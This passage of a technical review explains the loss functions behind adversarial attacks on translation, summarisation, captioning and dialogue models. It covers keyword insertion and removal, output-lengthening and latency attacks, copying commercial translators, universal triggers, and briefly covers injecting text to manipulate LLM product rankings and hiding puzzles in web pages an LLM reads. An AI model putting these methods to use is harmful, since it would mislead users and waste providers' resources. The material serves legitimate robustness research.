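Suppose "dog" and "cat" both have their smallest gap at position 2, where the clean word has a logit of 7.0, "dog" 5.8 and "cat" 6.1. The gaps are 1.2 for "dog" and 0.9 for "cat", so the loss is 2.1, and the attacker tries to raise both words' logits there. If some edits lower the clean word's logit to 6.7 and raise "dog" to 6.9 and "cat" to 7.2, the gap for "dog" becomes 0.3 and the gap for "cat" becomes −0.3. The loss falls to 0, but only "cat" appears in the output.

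The loss can't fall below zero while both keywords compete for position 2, because one keyword's lead is the other's deficit. With a margin of 0.5, the loss would reach −1.0 if each keyword won its own position, but an attacker who follows the gradient may never get there, because the route goes through positions where the gaps are much larger. With a margin of zero, the loss doesn't distinguish a tie at position 2 from separate wins, since both give the lowest possible value.

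Cheng and colleagues therefore add a mask, which replaces a hinge term with infinity when a keyword already has the largest logit at that position:

$$m_t(x) = \begin{cases} +\infty & \text{if the top word at position } t \text{ is in } K \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once "cat" occupies position 2, "dog" must go in a different position. If the other gaps haven't changed, the best remaining choice is position 1, with a gap of 4.0.

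The mask prevents the collision but doesn't find the best arrangement, because it applies only after one keyword, usually the closer one, has taken the position. In the example, the starting gaps for "cat" at position 2 and "dog" at position 1 totaled 0.9 + 4.0 = 4.9. "Dog" at position 2 and "cat" at position 3 would have totaled only 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.2. The method never compares the two arrangements, though these totals are only rough guides to the difficulty because the gaps change with every edit.

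Cheng and colleagues write that they ignore an occupied position when placing the remaining keywords, but their printed formula, read literally, also masks that position for the keyword that occupies it. After "cat" takes position 2, its own term there becomes infinite, and its smallest remaining gap is 3.0 at position 3. The loss would no longer reward the "cat" already in place, and the attack would start trying to add another one. This would happen even with a single keyword. The formula in Show-and-Fool avoids the problem by masking a position for one keyword only if a different keyword holds it. The term for "cat" then stays at −0.3 while "dog" moves to position 1. Cheng and colleagues' wording suggests that they intended the same rule.

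### Success by number of keywords

Cheng and colleagues chose their keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out words such as "a" and "the". For translation they used only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. An attack succeeded if every keyword appeared in the output. They used the same models and test sets as in the non-overlapping attack.

| Test set | Success, 1 keyword | Success, 2 keywords | Success, 3 keywords | Words changed, 1 / 2 / 3 keywords |
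|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, summarisation | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.0% | 2.0 / 5.0 / 8.9 |
| DUC2003, summarisation | 99.6% | 87.6% | 38.3% | 2.3 / 5.6 / 9.4 |
| DUC2004, summarisation | 99.6% | 87.8% | 37.4% | 2.2 / 5.1 / 9.3 |
| Multi30k, translation | 100% | 91.0% | 69.6% | 1.8 / 4.0 / 5.3 |

With one keyword, the keyword attack succeeded more often than the non-overlapping attack in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although they describe it as harder. On Gigaword, the success rates were 99.8% and 86.0%, and both attacks changed about two input words. This makes sense because the keyword has to appear at only one position in the output, while the non-overlapping attack has to replace the original word at every position.

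Each extra keyword is harder to insert than the last. On Gigaword, the success rate fell from 99.8% with one keyword to 43.0% with three, whereas it would have been about 99.4% if the keywords didn't affect each other. The summaries are short, so there are few positions for the keywords, and the decoder also has to find a sentence in which all three are probable. For captions, attacks with three keywords succeeded almost as often as attacks with one. Some of that difference must come from the summariser's discrete input. But Chen and colleagues also took all the keywords for an image from one caption that the model had generated for another photograph. "Dog", "cat" and "frisbee" fit easily into one sentence, unlike most sets of three words drawn at random from a news vocabulary. Nobody has tested Seq2Sick with three keywords that the summariser had already used in one headline, so it isn't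 clear how much of the fall is due to the choice of words.

The edits for three keywords are substantial, affecting 29% of the words in an average Gigaword input and 46% of those in an average Multi30k sentence. Translation may have the higher success rate because a translator renders nearly every input word. If an attacker inserts a word whose translation is the keyword, the keyword will probably appear in the output, whereas a summariser might leave an inserted word out.

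In one printed example, the attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes" to get the German words "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into a translation about two men jumping at a beach. "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog". In two other examples, the attack tried to get "police arrest" into a summary. It changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the summariser produced "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". In a report that Boris Yeltsin was at home nursing an infection, it replaced "nursing a" with "cops cops", and the summary became "yeltsin stays home after police arrest".

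Cheng and colleagues point out that their attack finds words that occurred alongside the keyword in the training data, rather than simply copying the keyword into the input. But a summary that mentions police is at least partly right about a text that mentions detectives. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that many keyword successes are invalid for similar reasons. The Yeltsin summary is a clearer error, since the altered text, though ungrammatical, contains no claim that anyone arrested him.

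The high success rates for one keyword were measured on word-level LSTMs. Against a Transformer that reads word pieces, Cheng and colleagues report a 17% lower success rate for one keyword, and the altered inputs were less similar to the originals. They attribute this to the Transformer's attention mechanism, which relates every input token to every other. But they also changed the vocabulary from words to word pieces, so either change could be responsible.

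### Removing a word from every position

To insert a word, an attacker only has to make it outscore every other word at one position, so the keyword loss takes a minimum over positions. To remove a word, the attacker has to make some other word outscore it at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues' removal loss lowers the word's probability only where it appeared in the clean translation, so the word might still appear elsewhere. The translation model might also switch to a synonym, which removes the word but leaves the translation correct.

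Wu and colleagues use a loss that covers both cases. They collect the dictionary translations of a source word, split them into the model's word pieces, and call the resulting set $H$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{removal}} = \sum_{t} \sum_{h \in H} \max\Big\{0,\; z_t^{(h)} - \max_{i \notin H} z_t^{(i)} + \mu\Big\}$$

and it reaches zero when every piece in $H$ trails the best word piece outside $H$ by at least the margin $\mu$, at every position. Apart from a constant, each term has the same shape as one in the non-overlapping loss. The rival has to come from outside $H$, so the attacker gains nothing by exchanging one correct translation for another. A side effect is that the loss also penalises unrelated words that happen to contain a piece in $H$.

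Reversing the sign of the keyword loss would not give a good removal loss. The hinge is flat where the keyword leads by more than $\epsilon$, which is where an insertion attack ends but a removal attack starts, so the removal attack would have no gradient to follow. The log-loss has no flat part, so Ebrahimi and colleagues could use it for both purposes by reversing its sign.

### Cross-entropy at the easiest position

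*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) combines the log-loss with the free choice of position. The attack first finds the position $k$ where the keyword has the smallest gap, as Seq2Sick does. It then minimises the keyword's cross-entropy at $k$, which is the negative log of its probability there. After each step, it translates the altered sentence and chooses the position again. A second term in the objective keeps the altered words close in meaning to the originals.

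The hinge loss compares the keyword only with its strongest rival, while cross-entropy takes all the rivals into account. Suppose the keyword has a logit of 2.0 at some position, its three main rivals have 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, and the rest of the vocabulary is negligible. The hinge loss is 1.0, and it falls at the same rate whether the keyword's logit rises or the strongest rival's logit falls. If an edit cuts the strongest rival from 3.0 to 2.0, the loss falls only to 0.9, because the word at 2.9 is now in front. Under cross-entropy, the keyword's probability is 0.12, and the loss pushes down each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability (0.32, 0.29 and 0.26). This can make cross-entropy a better guide when several words are nearly tied.

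The losses also differ once the keyword has the highest logit. Suppose an edit raises its logit to 3.5 and leaves the rivals unchanged, so that it leads by 0.5. With a margin of 0.5, the hinge loss is then at its minimum, and the attacker can concentrate on other keywords or on keeping the input close to the original. Raising the logit further would still lower the cross-entropy loss, because the keyword's probability is only 0.38. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants one word and stops when it appears, but an attacker who wants several can waste edits on words that are already in the output.

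*Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) describes a compromise for attacks that target a whole sentence. It keeps the log-loss but multiplies a word's term by a small number once that word has the highest probability at its position, so words that the model already produces have little influence on the search.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested their attack and Seq2Sick on Transformer translators, using 1,000 English sentences for each target language. The first keyword in the table is the French or German word for "war". For each of the others, they chose the position where the $n$-th most likely word had the smallest gap and used that word.

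| Keyword | French, cross-entropy attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, cross-entropy attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| 2nd most likely | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th most likely | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| 100th most likely | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

The cross-entropy attack outperformed Seq2Sick in all eight comparisons, by the largest margin for "war" in German. It was also faster, taking 8.2 seconds per sentence for the French keyword, compared with 38.4 for Seq2Sick. Capitalisation may explain part of the German result. Sadrizadeh and colleagues print the keyword as "krieg", but German capitalises its nouns. If they used the lower-case form in the experiment, the target for both attacks was a word that the translator would rarely produce.

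These success rates don't drop sharply for unlikely words as Ebrahimi and colleagues' did. For French, the cross-entropy attack did better with the 100th most likely word than with the 2nd. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only character edits, and they required the new word to replace a particular old one while the rest of the translation stayed the same. Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaced whole words and accepted the keyword anywhere in the translation, even if the rest changed. These differences explain why Sadrizadeh and colleagues' rates are higher, but not why they rise as the keyword becomes less likely. The edits did become less faithful, with the average similarity between the original and altered French inputs falling from 0.91 for the 2nd most likely word to 0.84 for the 100th.

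Another odd result is that "war" was easier to insert into the French translations than the model's own second choice, though most of the sentences presumably had little to do with war. One possible reason is that an attacker can add "war" or a related word to the English sentence for the model to translate, while the second most likely item at some position may be a fragment or a grammatical word with no clear English equivalent to add. If so, many of the successes counted for "war" are correct translations of altered sentences.

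Inserting a likely word can be harmless even when the attack is valid. In one example, the sentence says that no money from a rescue package should go on additional bureaucracy, and the keyword is the French "programme". Seq2Sick replaced "package" with "Programs", which the translator correctly rendered as "programmes". The cross-entropy attack kept "rescue package" and replaced "bureaucracy" with a form of "workforce". This distant edit changed the translation of "rescue package" from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage", but both are reasonable translations.

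### Does the choice of loss explain the difference?

The comparison with Seq2Sick can't show that cross-entropy is the better loss, because the attacks differ in other ways. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measure similarity between words with a separate language model, while Seq2Sick uses the translator's own embeddings. They also retry failed attacks up to twice, with a weaker penalty on changes to the input.

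In a cleaner comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the keyword attack on captions with the hinge loss and then with a log-probability loss that uses each keyword's most probable position.

| Keywords | Success, hinge | Success, log-probability | Distortion, hinge | Distortion, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 99.2% | 1.59 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 96.9% | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 96.0% | 95.7% | 2.63 | 2.12 |

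The log-probability loss did slightly better with one keyword, and it needed smaller changes to the images whether there were one, two or three. With two or three keywords, the success rates are too close to tell apart on 1,000 images. Results on images may not carry over to text, but they make it unlikely that the loss alone explains a gap like the one between 83.8% and 27.4%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hinge loss for testing models in general, because some defences push softmax probabilities close to 0 or 1. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes near those extremes. This is a good argument against using the probability itself as a loss, but a weaker one against the log-probability, whose derivative, $1-p$, is nearly 1 for an improbable keyword. For such a keyword, the gradient disappears only if the computer rounds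 the probability to zero before taking the log.

A better argument for the hinge loss is that the attacker can set the margin, and a larger margin seems to help an attack work on a different model. Chen and colleagues took images altered to fool one captioning model and gave them to another, this time with whole captions as targets. They compared a hinge loss with a margin of 5 and the log-probability loss, at settings that gave about the same average distortion (10.95 and 10.88). The second model's captions matched the targets slightly better with the hinge loss, with a single-word BLEU score of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for the log-probability loss.

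How the attacker chooses the keyword's position probably matters more than which of these losses they use. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that their success rate drops sharply if they fix the position in advance, though they don't give a figure. An edit can add a word near the start of the translation and shift every later word one place to the right. A keyword that fitted well at position 5 then fits at position 6, but a loss tied to position 5 keeps pushing it into a place where another word belongs. Suppose the gaps at three positions are 4.0, 1.2 and 6.0, and an edit changes them to 0.8, 2.5 and 5.0. An attacker who committed to position 2 still has a gap of 2.5 to close, while one who chooses again can switch to position 1, where the gap is only 0.8. Fixing the position also rules out translations with the keyword elsewhere, which the attacker would have accepted.

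### Keyword losses since 2025

Recent attacks on language models have gone back to cross-entropy at fixed positions, in settings where the position is part of the goal. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) deals with language models that rank products. The attacker adds text to a product's description and wants the model to put that product first. The loss is the average cross-entropy of the $m$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ in the product's name, at the point where the model names its top choice:

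$$L = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the added text. A name further down the list would be no use to this attacker, so there is nothing to gain from a free position. A second term favours added text that the language model itself finds probable, to keep it readable.

In speech translation, an attacker can alter the audio and may want to control more than one word of the output. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that try to produce a sentence with a chosen meaning, including one in which the attacker plays the altered audio aloud at a conference.

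Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, use a keyword loss to change the model instead of its input. Their attacker runs a program on the same machine as a language model and exploits a hardware weakness to flip individual bits of the model's parameters in memory. The aim is to make the model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as Chimborazo for the highest mountain in the world. The attacker writes out the false answer, marks its keywords, and minimises the average cross-entropy at the marked positions only:

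$$L_T = -\frac{1}{N_T} \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(y_i \in K_T)\, \log P(y_i \mid x, i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ of the false answer, $K_T$ is the set of keywords, and $N_T$ is the number of positions that contain a keyword. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so the attacker does not optimize the exact wording of the rest.

Guo and colleagues report successful attacks with fewer than 50 flipped bits. Unlike an altered input, altered parameters affect the answers to all later questions, so the attacker also has to limit the damage they do. Guo and colleagues therefore choose each bit by weighing its effect on the keywords against its effect on the model's performance on unrelated text.

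## What other failures can a loss aim at?

The losses described so far determine which words appear in the output. An attacker may also want to make the output run on for hundreds of words, make a garbled input produce a chosen sentence, or find a single phrase that ruins the translation of any text it follows.

### Keeping the model writing

A decoder stops when it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length set by its developers. Each extra token requires another run of the decoder, so longer outputs take more time and energy. But an attacker can't use gradients to maximise the length, because it is a whole number. Most small changes to the input don't affect it, and a few change it abruptly.

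Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used a hinge loss instead. If the current output has $k$ tokens, including the end-of-sequence token (eos), the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{length}} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(\text{eos})} - \max_{i \neq \text{eos}} z_t^{(i)}\Big\}$$

This is Cheng and colleagues' non-overlapping loss with eos in place of the clean word. Suppose the output is three words followed by eos, the margin $\epsilon$ is 0.5, and the differences at the four positions are −6.0, −4.0, −3.0 and 1.2. The first three terms are already at their floor, so only the last position, where the decoder stopped, can still lower the loss. Once an edit pushes that difference below zero, the decoder produces a fourth word and continues. The attacker then recomputes the loss for the longer output. The loss doesn't predict whether the new output will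 be one word longer or a hundred, because it covers only positions up to the old stopping point.

Wang and colleagues attacked a German-to-English LSTM translator with 100 sentences whose clean translations were at most 75 tokens long. They report outputs up to 50 times as long as the input. The model translated one sentence, about handing a weapon through a fence, as the word "names" repeated hundreds of times. Other outputs ended in long strings of question marks, which suggests that after writing several identical tokens, a decoder can get stuck repeating them.

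Very long translations were rare when the attacker could change only some of the words. Randomly replacing 30% of the tokens gave 79 translations longer than 100 tokens in a million attempts, though one search reached 312 tokens where the original sequence had 6. The gradient attack also rarely succeeded at the tighter limits. But when Wang and colleagues let it change the embeddings freely, without requiring them to match real words, it produced more than 500 tokens every time.

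That result again points to the discrete input as the main obstacle, but their experiment on image captions suggests that a continuous input doesn't help much if the model has never learned to produce anything like the target. They attacked the captioning model Show-and-Tell, which Chen and colleagues had forced to produce almost any caption it had generated before. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. Even so, only one of 500 images led to a caption longer than 20 words, the maximum in the training data, and that caption had 25 words.

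The search may also have missed inputs that would have worked. To rule this out for a much smaller model, which reads one to three handwritten digits from an image, Wang and colleagues used a solver that can examine every permitted input. It looks for the input that maximises

$$\min_{t = 1, \ldots, K} \Big[\max_{i \neq \text{eos}} z_t^{(i)} - z_t^{(\text{eos})}\Big]$$

where $K$ is the length to be ruled out. The minimum is there because a single win for eos ends the output. If the best value is negative, eos must win somewhere in the first $K$ positions, and no permitted input can make the output longer. The solver proved this for small changes to the images. For larger changes it often reached its 30-minute limit without an answer.

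### One word, twenty seconds

Later attacks needed far fewer edits. *NMTSloth* (2022) describes a study of 1,455 public translation systems and an attack that delays the end-of-sequence token. Feng, Han and colleagues (2022) extended the attack to other text generators in *LLMEffiChecker*. In one of their examples, inserting the letter "b" into a German sentence raised translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

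Their loss uses probabilities instead of logits. With $o_t$ for the token that the model currently produces at position $t$, the attacker minimises

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big(p_t^{(\text{eos})} + p_t^{(o_t)}\Big)$$

The first term makes stopping less likely, and the second makes the current output less likely, which is meant to steer the decoder away from a sentence that would otherwise end naturally. At the last position the current token is eos, so both terms include its probability.

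The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain to stop, which is a weakness in a loss meant to prevent stopping. But Feng and colleagues use the gradient only to find the most influential input word and propose replacements. They then run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the longest output. Their black-box version uses no gradient. It deletes each input word in turn to find the one whose deletion changes the output length most, then tries random replacements for that word.

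The table gives the average increase in output length for six translators after one token replacement. The cap is the maximum output length in tokens.

| Translator | Cap | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 2,698% | 2,557% | 4.3% |
| MarianMT | 512 | 232% | 223% | −0.1% |
| U-DL | 200 | 604% | 503% | 0.6% |
| T5 | 200 | 307% | 319% | 7.1% |
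| AllenAI | 200 | 25% | 71% | 1.7% |
| FairSeq | 200 | 34% | 42% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues' own implementation of Seq2Sick barely changed the output's length, so an attack that makes the output different doesn't also make it long. The black-box attack did better than the white-box one on three of the six translators. As with untargeted damage, the gradient adds little when many different edits would work.

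The size of these increases depends partly on the cap. A translation that normally takes 18 tokens can grow at most 28-fold under a cap of 512, and 11-fold under a cap of 200. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that 1,370 of the 1,455 systems in the *NMTSloth* study had caps between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the usual length of their outputs. They warn that when an attack reaches the cap, the reported increase reflects the system's configuration as much as the attack. Other factors also matter, since the increases for the two translators with a cap of 512 differ by a factor of more than ten.

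Feng and colleagues argue that developers can't simply lower the cap. In a collection of United Nations documents, half of the Russian translations from Chinese had more than about 42 tokens, so a cap of 42 would cut them off. But the longest had 180 tokens, so a cap of 200 wouldn't have cut off any of them.

The validity of a length attack is also easier to check than that of an attack on particular words, because no correct translation of a seven-word question is 500 tokens long, whatever the words are.

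### DGSlow: long and irrelevant replies

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation, but an attacker posing as a user can change only the latest message. *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks on accuracy alone have little effect here, because the rest of the conversation still guides the model. The paper's attack, DGSlow, tries to make the reply both inaccurate and long.

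For accuracy, it minimises $L_{\text{ll}}$, which is the ordinary log-loss of a reference reply $y$ with its sign reversed. The reply's probability depends on a short description of the character the bot plays, $c$, the conversation so far, $h$, and the user's latest message, $x$. For length, DGSlow minimises the lead of the end-of-sequence token over the average logit, weighted by probability:

$$L_{\text{eos}} = \sum_t \Big(z_t^{(\text{eos})} - \sum_i p_t^{(i)} z_t^{(i)}\Big)$$

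A penalty, $\max(0,\, 0.7 - \rho)$, applies if the similarity $\rho$ between the original and altered messages falls below 0.7. Li and colleagues add it to $L_{\text{eos}}$ to get the complete length loss, $L_{\text{stop}}$.

An edit can lower $L_{\text{eos}}$ even though it makes the model more likely to stop. Suppose only eos and one other word have a real chance at some position. If eos's logit leads by 1.0, its probability is 0.73 and the term is 0.27. If it leads by 3.0, its probability is 0.95 but the term is only 0.14, because the weighted average is now almost entirely eos's own logit. The effect is milder if the program treats the probabilities as fixed weights, but the loss's gradient is still smallest where the model is most likely to stop. Wang and colleagues' hinge loss has neither problem.

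Different edits may lower the two losses, and one gradient may be much larger than the other. DGSlow weights the gradients as $g = \alpha_1 g_{\text{ll}} + \alpha_2 g_{\text{stop}}$, with weights that add up to 1 and make $g$ as short as possible. If the gradients are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the combined gradient is $(0.3, 0.9)$. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate, whereas with equal weights the accuracy loss would fall nine times as fast. At a Pareto-stationary point, no direction improves both losses, and the combined gradient is zero.

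DGSlow uses the combined gradient to decide which words of the message to replace, up to five in all. It then scores each altered message $\hat{x}$ by what the model does with it:

$$\varphi(\hat{x}) = \frac{\text{length of the reply}}{\sum_t P(y_t \mid c, h, \hat{x}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

A high score means a long reply and an improbable reference. Because this step measures the reply's actual length, it can make up for some of the faults in $L_{\text{eos}}$.

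Li and colleagues tested three models on four sets of conversations. The table covers two of the sets, Blended Skill Talk and EmpatheticDialogues. Each cell gives the average reply length in tokens, followed by the success rate for the attacks. "Best accuracy attack" is whichever of four accuracy-only attacks succeeded most often.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Best accuracy attack | NMTSloth | DGSlow |
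|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, Blended | 16.1 | 16.7 / 39.3% | 22.2 / 55.4% | 25.5 / 71.4% |
| BART, Blended | 14.9 | 19.1 / 29.1% | 23.7 / 42.5% | 23.5 / 48.0% |
| T5, Blended | 14.1 | 16.0 / 27.4% | 27.3 / 48.6% | 28.7 / 57.1% |
| DialoGPT, Empathetic | 14.5 | 15.3 / 52.7% | 23.8 / 65.5% | 24.7 / 69.8% |
| BART, Empathetic | 14.7 | 22.3 / 70.5% | 30.0 / 86.9% | 34.3 / 98.4% |
| T5, Empathetic | 15.2 | 17.1 / 47.5% | 35.9 / 90.2% | 38.8 / 94.2% |

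DGSlow had the highest success rate in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. More surprisingly, NMTSloth came second in all twelve, ahead of every attack designed to reduce accuracy, although it targets only output length.

The definition of success explains much of this. An attack succeeds if the altered message stays similar enough to the original and the average of three scores for the reply's overlap with the reference falls by any amount. Extra words that don't match the reference usually lower such scores, so a reply can count as a failure just for being too long. In one example, the attacker changed "talk" to "think" and "love" to "like" in a message about food. The reply got worse but stayed mostly relevant. The bot still listed some dishes it liked, then added that it talks a lot on IRC, an old chat network mentioned in its character description.

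Li and colleagues also tested a version of DGSlow that used only the length loss and picked the longest replies. Against BART, it succeeded 46% to 90% of the time, depending on which of the four datasets was used. Adding the accuracy objective raised the success rates by 2 to 9 percentage points, so most of DGSlow's success comes from length. The replies are still short, averaging at most 39 tokens, so the attack wastes readers' time more than it adds to the server's workload.

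### Beyond the end-of-sequence token

Losses on the end-of-sequence token work less well for very long outputs. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, argues that these losses use probabilities from a single pass through the model, while the real output depends on every token the model has already produced. Gu and colleagues also note that the attacker has less control over the stopping point as the output grows.

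Some recent attacks aim to cause the repetitive loops that Wang and colleagues noticed in 2019. LoopLLM, one of the attacks in Gu and colleagues' survey, pushes a language model into repeating itself. The model's outputs reached over 90% of the maximum length, compared with about 20% for attacks that only delay the end-of-sequence token. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) uses one loss to discourage stopping and another to reward repetition.

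The older end-of-sequence loss still matters in other settings. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer in speech. With this loss, the attack succeeded in 84% of cases and the average output was 950 tokens. Without it, the figures were 12% and 289 tokens. Giving the loss too much weight made the attack worse because it dominated the other objectives. The content of the spoken answers was much the same as before, but they included long stretches of near silence.

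### Copying a commercial translator

Nearly all the losses above need the model's logits or probabilities, which commercial translation services don't return. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) built copies of the services and attacked those instead.

To copy a translation service, they sent it English sentences, collected its German translations, and trained their own model on the pairs as if the translations were correct. They used about 4.5 million sentences for each of three services, Google, Bing and Systran, and estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. On a standard set of news sentences, the services scored 32.0, 32.9 and 27.8 BLEU, and the copies were within 0.6 BLEU of them. On transcribed talks, a kind of text they hadn't used for copying, the gap was at most 0.9. They also copied Google's Nepali-to-English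 translator, which scored 22.1. The copy scored 22.0, while the best public system scored 15.1.

Two translation systems can be equally good and still make different mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues also compared the copies' translations directly with the services'. The BLEU scores between them were 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. For comparison, two models they trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, though on another dataset and language pair.

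They first used the copies for a targeted flip, which replaces one word of the translation with another. The loss is the cross-entropy of the new word at the old word's position, much like Ebrahimi and colleagues' replacement loss. In one example, changing 100°F to 102°F in a call for help made Google translate the temperature into German as a comfortable 22°C instead of 39°C.

For a systematic test, they took 200 news sentences and tried to turn a random word in each translation into its opposite. They barred the attacker from using the English word for the target or its synonyms, which prevents the easiest kind of false success. The transfer rate in the table is the share of successful attacks on the copy that also worked on the real service. The last two columns are for the nonsense attack described in the next part.

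| Service | Flips, success on copy | Flips, transfer | Nonsense, success on copy | Nonsense, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Flips succeeded on more than three quarters of the sentences for every copy and required changing 10% to 13% of the input tokens. The transfer rate counts only attacks that succeeded on the copy, so the share of all sentences that fooled the real service is lower, at about 19% for Google, 18% for Systran and 10% for Bing. An attacker who needs only one bad translation can try more sentences.

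Attacks transferred better from the copy than from a model trained without Google's output. Wallace and colleagues trained a translator of the same design on a standard public dataset, with its human translations instead of Google's. Attacks on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the copy's rate. They don't say which attack they used, but 8.8% is half the copy's rate for nonsense and less than half its rate for flips. Both models learned from the same English sentences, so the copy's advantage must come from Google's own translations, including their mistakes. An attacker who never queries the service can still fool it occasionally.

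All these results date from April 2020. The companies have since replaced the systems, and Wallace and colleagues reported the faults to all three before that. The specific inputs are unlikely to work now, but the method doesn't depend on any of them. (Wallace and colleagues also tested a defence, in which the service returns slightly different translations to mislead anyone copying it.)

### A chosen sentence from nonsense

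Most attacks try to change the output while keeping the input nearly fixed. Wallace and colleagues do the reverse to produce what they call malicious nonsense. They start with a sentence that already has the translation they want, such as a threat, and replace its tokens one at a time while keeping the translation the same. The attacker minimises the ordinary log-loss of the original translation so that each replacement disturbs it as little as possible. The search stops just before the translation would change.

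Starting from the answer ensures that the model can produce the target, since the attacker already has one input that works. But the final input may not be nonsense, because the loss doesn't reward removing meaning. The search could end at a paraphrase, although Wallace and colleagues say this rarely happened.

In the paper's example, Google translated a garbled line into the German for "I will bomb the country". A reader can still make out a distorted form of "bomb" in the input, so the translation is arguably a good guess at the intended text. In the test on 200 news sentences, the attack replaced only 29% to 37% of the tokens on average, leaving about two thirds of each sentence intact. The success rates of around 90% show that translation systems often produce a meaningful translation from damaged text, but they don't measure how often the input had lost the meaning given in the translation.

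### One phrase for every sentence

The attacks so far need a new search for each input. A universal attack searches once, for a phrase that works after any sentence. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ be a batch of sentences, $\hat{y}_j$ the clean translation of $x_j$, and $a$ the phrase. With $J$ for the log-loss and $x_j + a$ for the sentence followed by the phrase, the average loss is

$$\bar{J}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} J(x_j + a,\, \hat{y}_j)$$

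All $N$ input sentences contain the same phrase, so the gradient for each token in the phrase is the average of its gradients across the sentences. The attacker starts with seven random tokens and uses this average to replace them one at a time. Effects specific to one sentence tend to cancel out, leaving a direction that affects many sentences.

Wallace and colleagues maximise $\bar{J}$ to spoil translations, since a high loss makes the clean translations improbable. They minimise it to cut translations short. If the model still gives exactly the clean translation after someone has added a phrase to the source text, it has left the phrase out. The clean translation ends with the end-of-sequence token, so a phrase with a low $\bar{J}$ makes the decoder likely to stop at the end of the clean translation. Wallace and colleagues found that any text after the phrase often disappeared too, although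 the loss as they describe it does not cover such text.

Averaging the loss over a batch works better when the attacker minimises the loss than when the attacker maximises it. Suppose an attacker wants to spoil the translations of three sentences. One candidate token raises the log-loss by 6.0 for the first sentence and 0 for the other two, while another raises it by 1.5 for all three. The average increases are 2.0 and 1.5, so the attacker picks the first token, which affects only one sentence. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a few ruined sentences can dominate the average. But it can't fall below zero, so when the attacker minimises it, the sentences on which the attack still fails dominate the average, as a universal attack requires.

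The spoiling attack was nevertheless very effective on Systran. The search found one German word repeated seven times. When Wallace and colleagues added this sequence to the 200 test sentences, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its translations of the original sentences. Two random sequences of seven tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8. Some of the drop with random tokens may only reflect the translated tokens at the end of the output, since BLEU penalizes unmatched words. Those extra words can't explain a drop to 5.46, which means almost none of the original translation survived.

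For the omission attack, they wrote 100 test inputs, each containing a sentence, then the phrase, then more text, and checked Bing's translations by hand. In 76 of them, the phrase and everything after it was missing or replaced by punctuation. They tested each universal attack on only one service, so it isn't clear how far either result extends to the others.

### Harm and visibility

Someone who reads a translation usually can't read the original, so the harm from a bad translation depends on whether it looks wrong. The spoiled Systran translations clearly do, as does an output that repeats one word 300 times. Readers of the Systran translations lose the content but won't act on a false version of it, so the harm is mostly that the service becomes useless for that text.

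With long outputs, though, the main victim may be someone who never sees them, such as the model's provider. Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who keeps a provider's computers busy, and Feng and colleagues found that their inputs drained a phone's battery more than 30 times as fast as normal ones. According to Gu and colleagues, whether a slow response becomes a real failure depends on the system around the model, including its time limits, its spare capacity and how many users share the same machine. These attacks can also be hard to notice. In one that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker hides puzzles in web pages that a language model consults. The model uses up to 46 times as much computation but still answers correctly, so the user notices only a delay.

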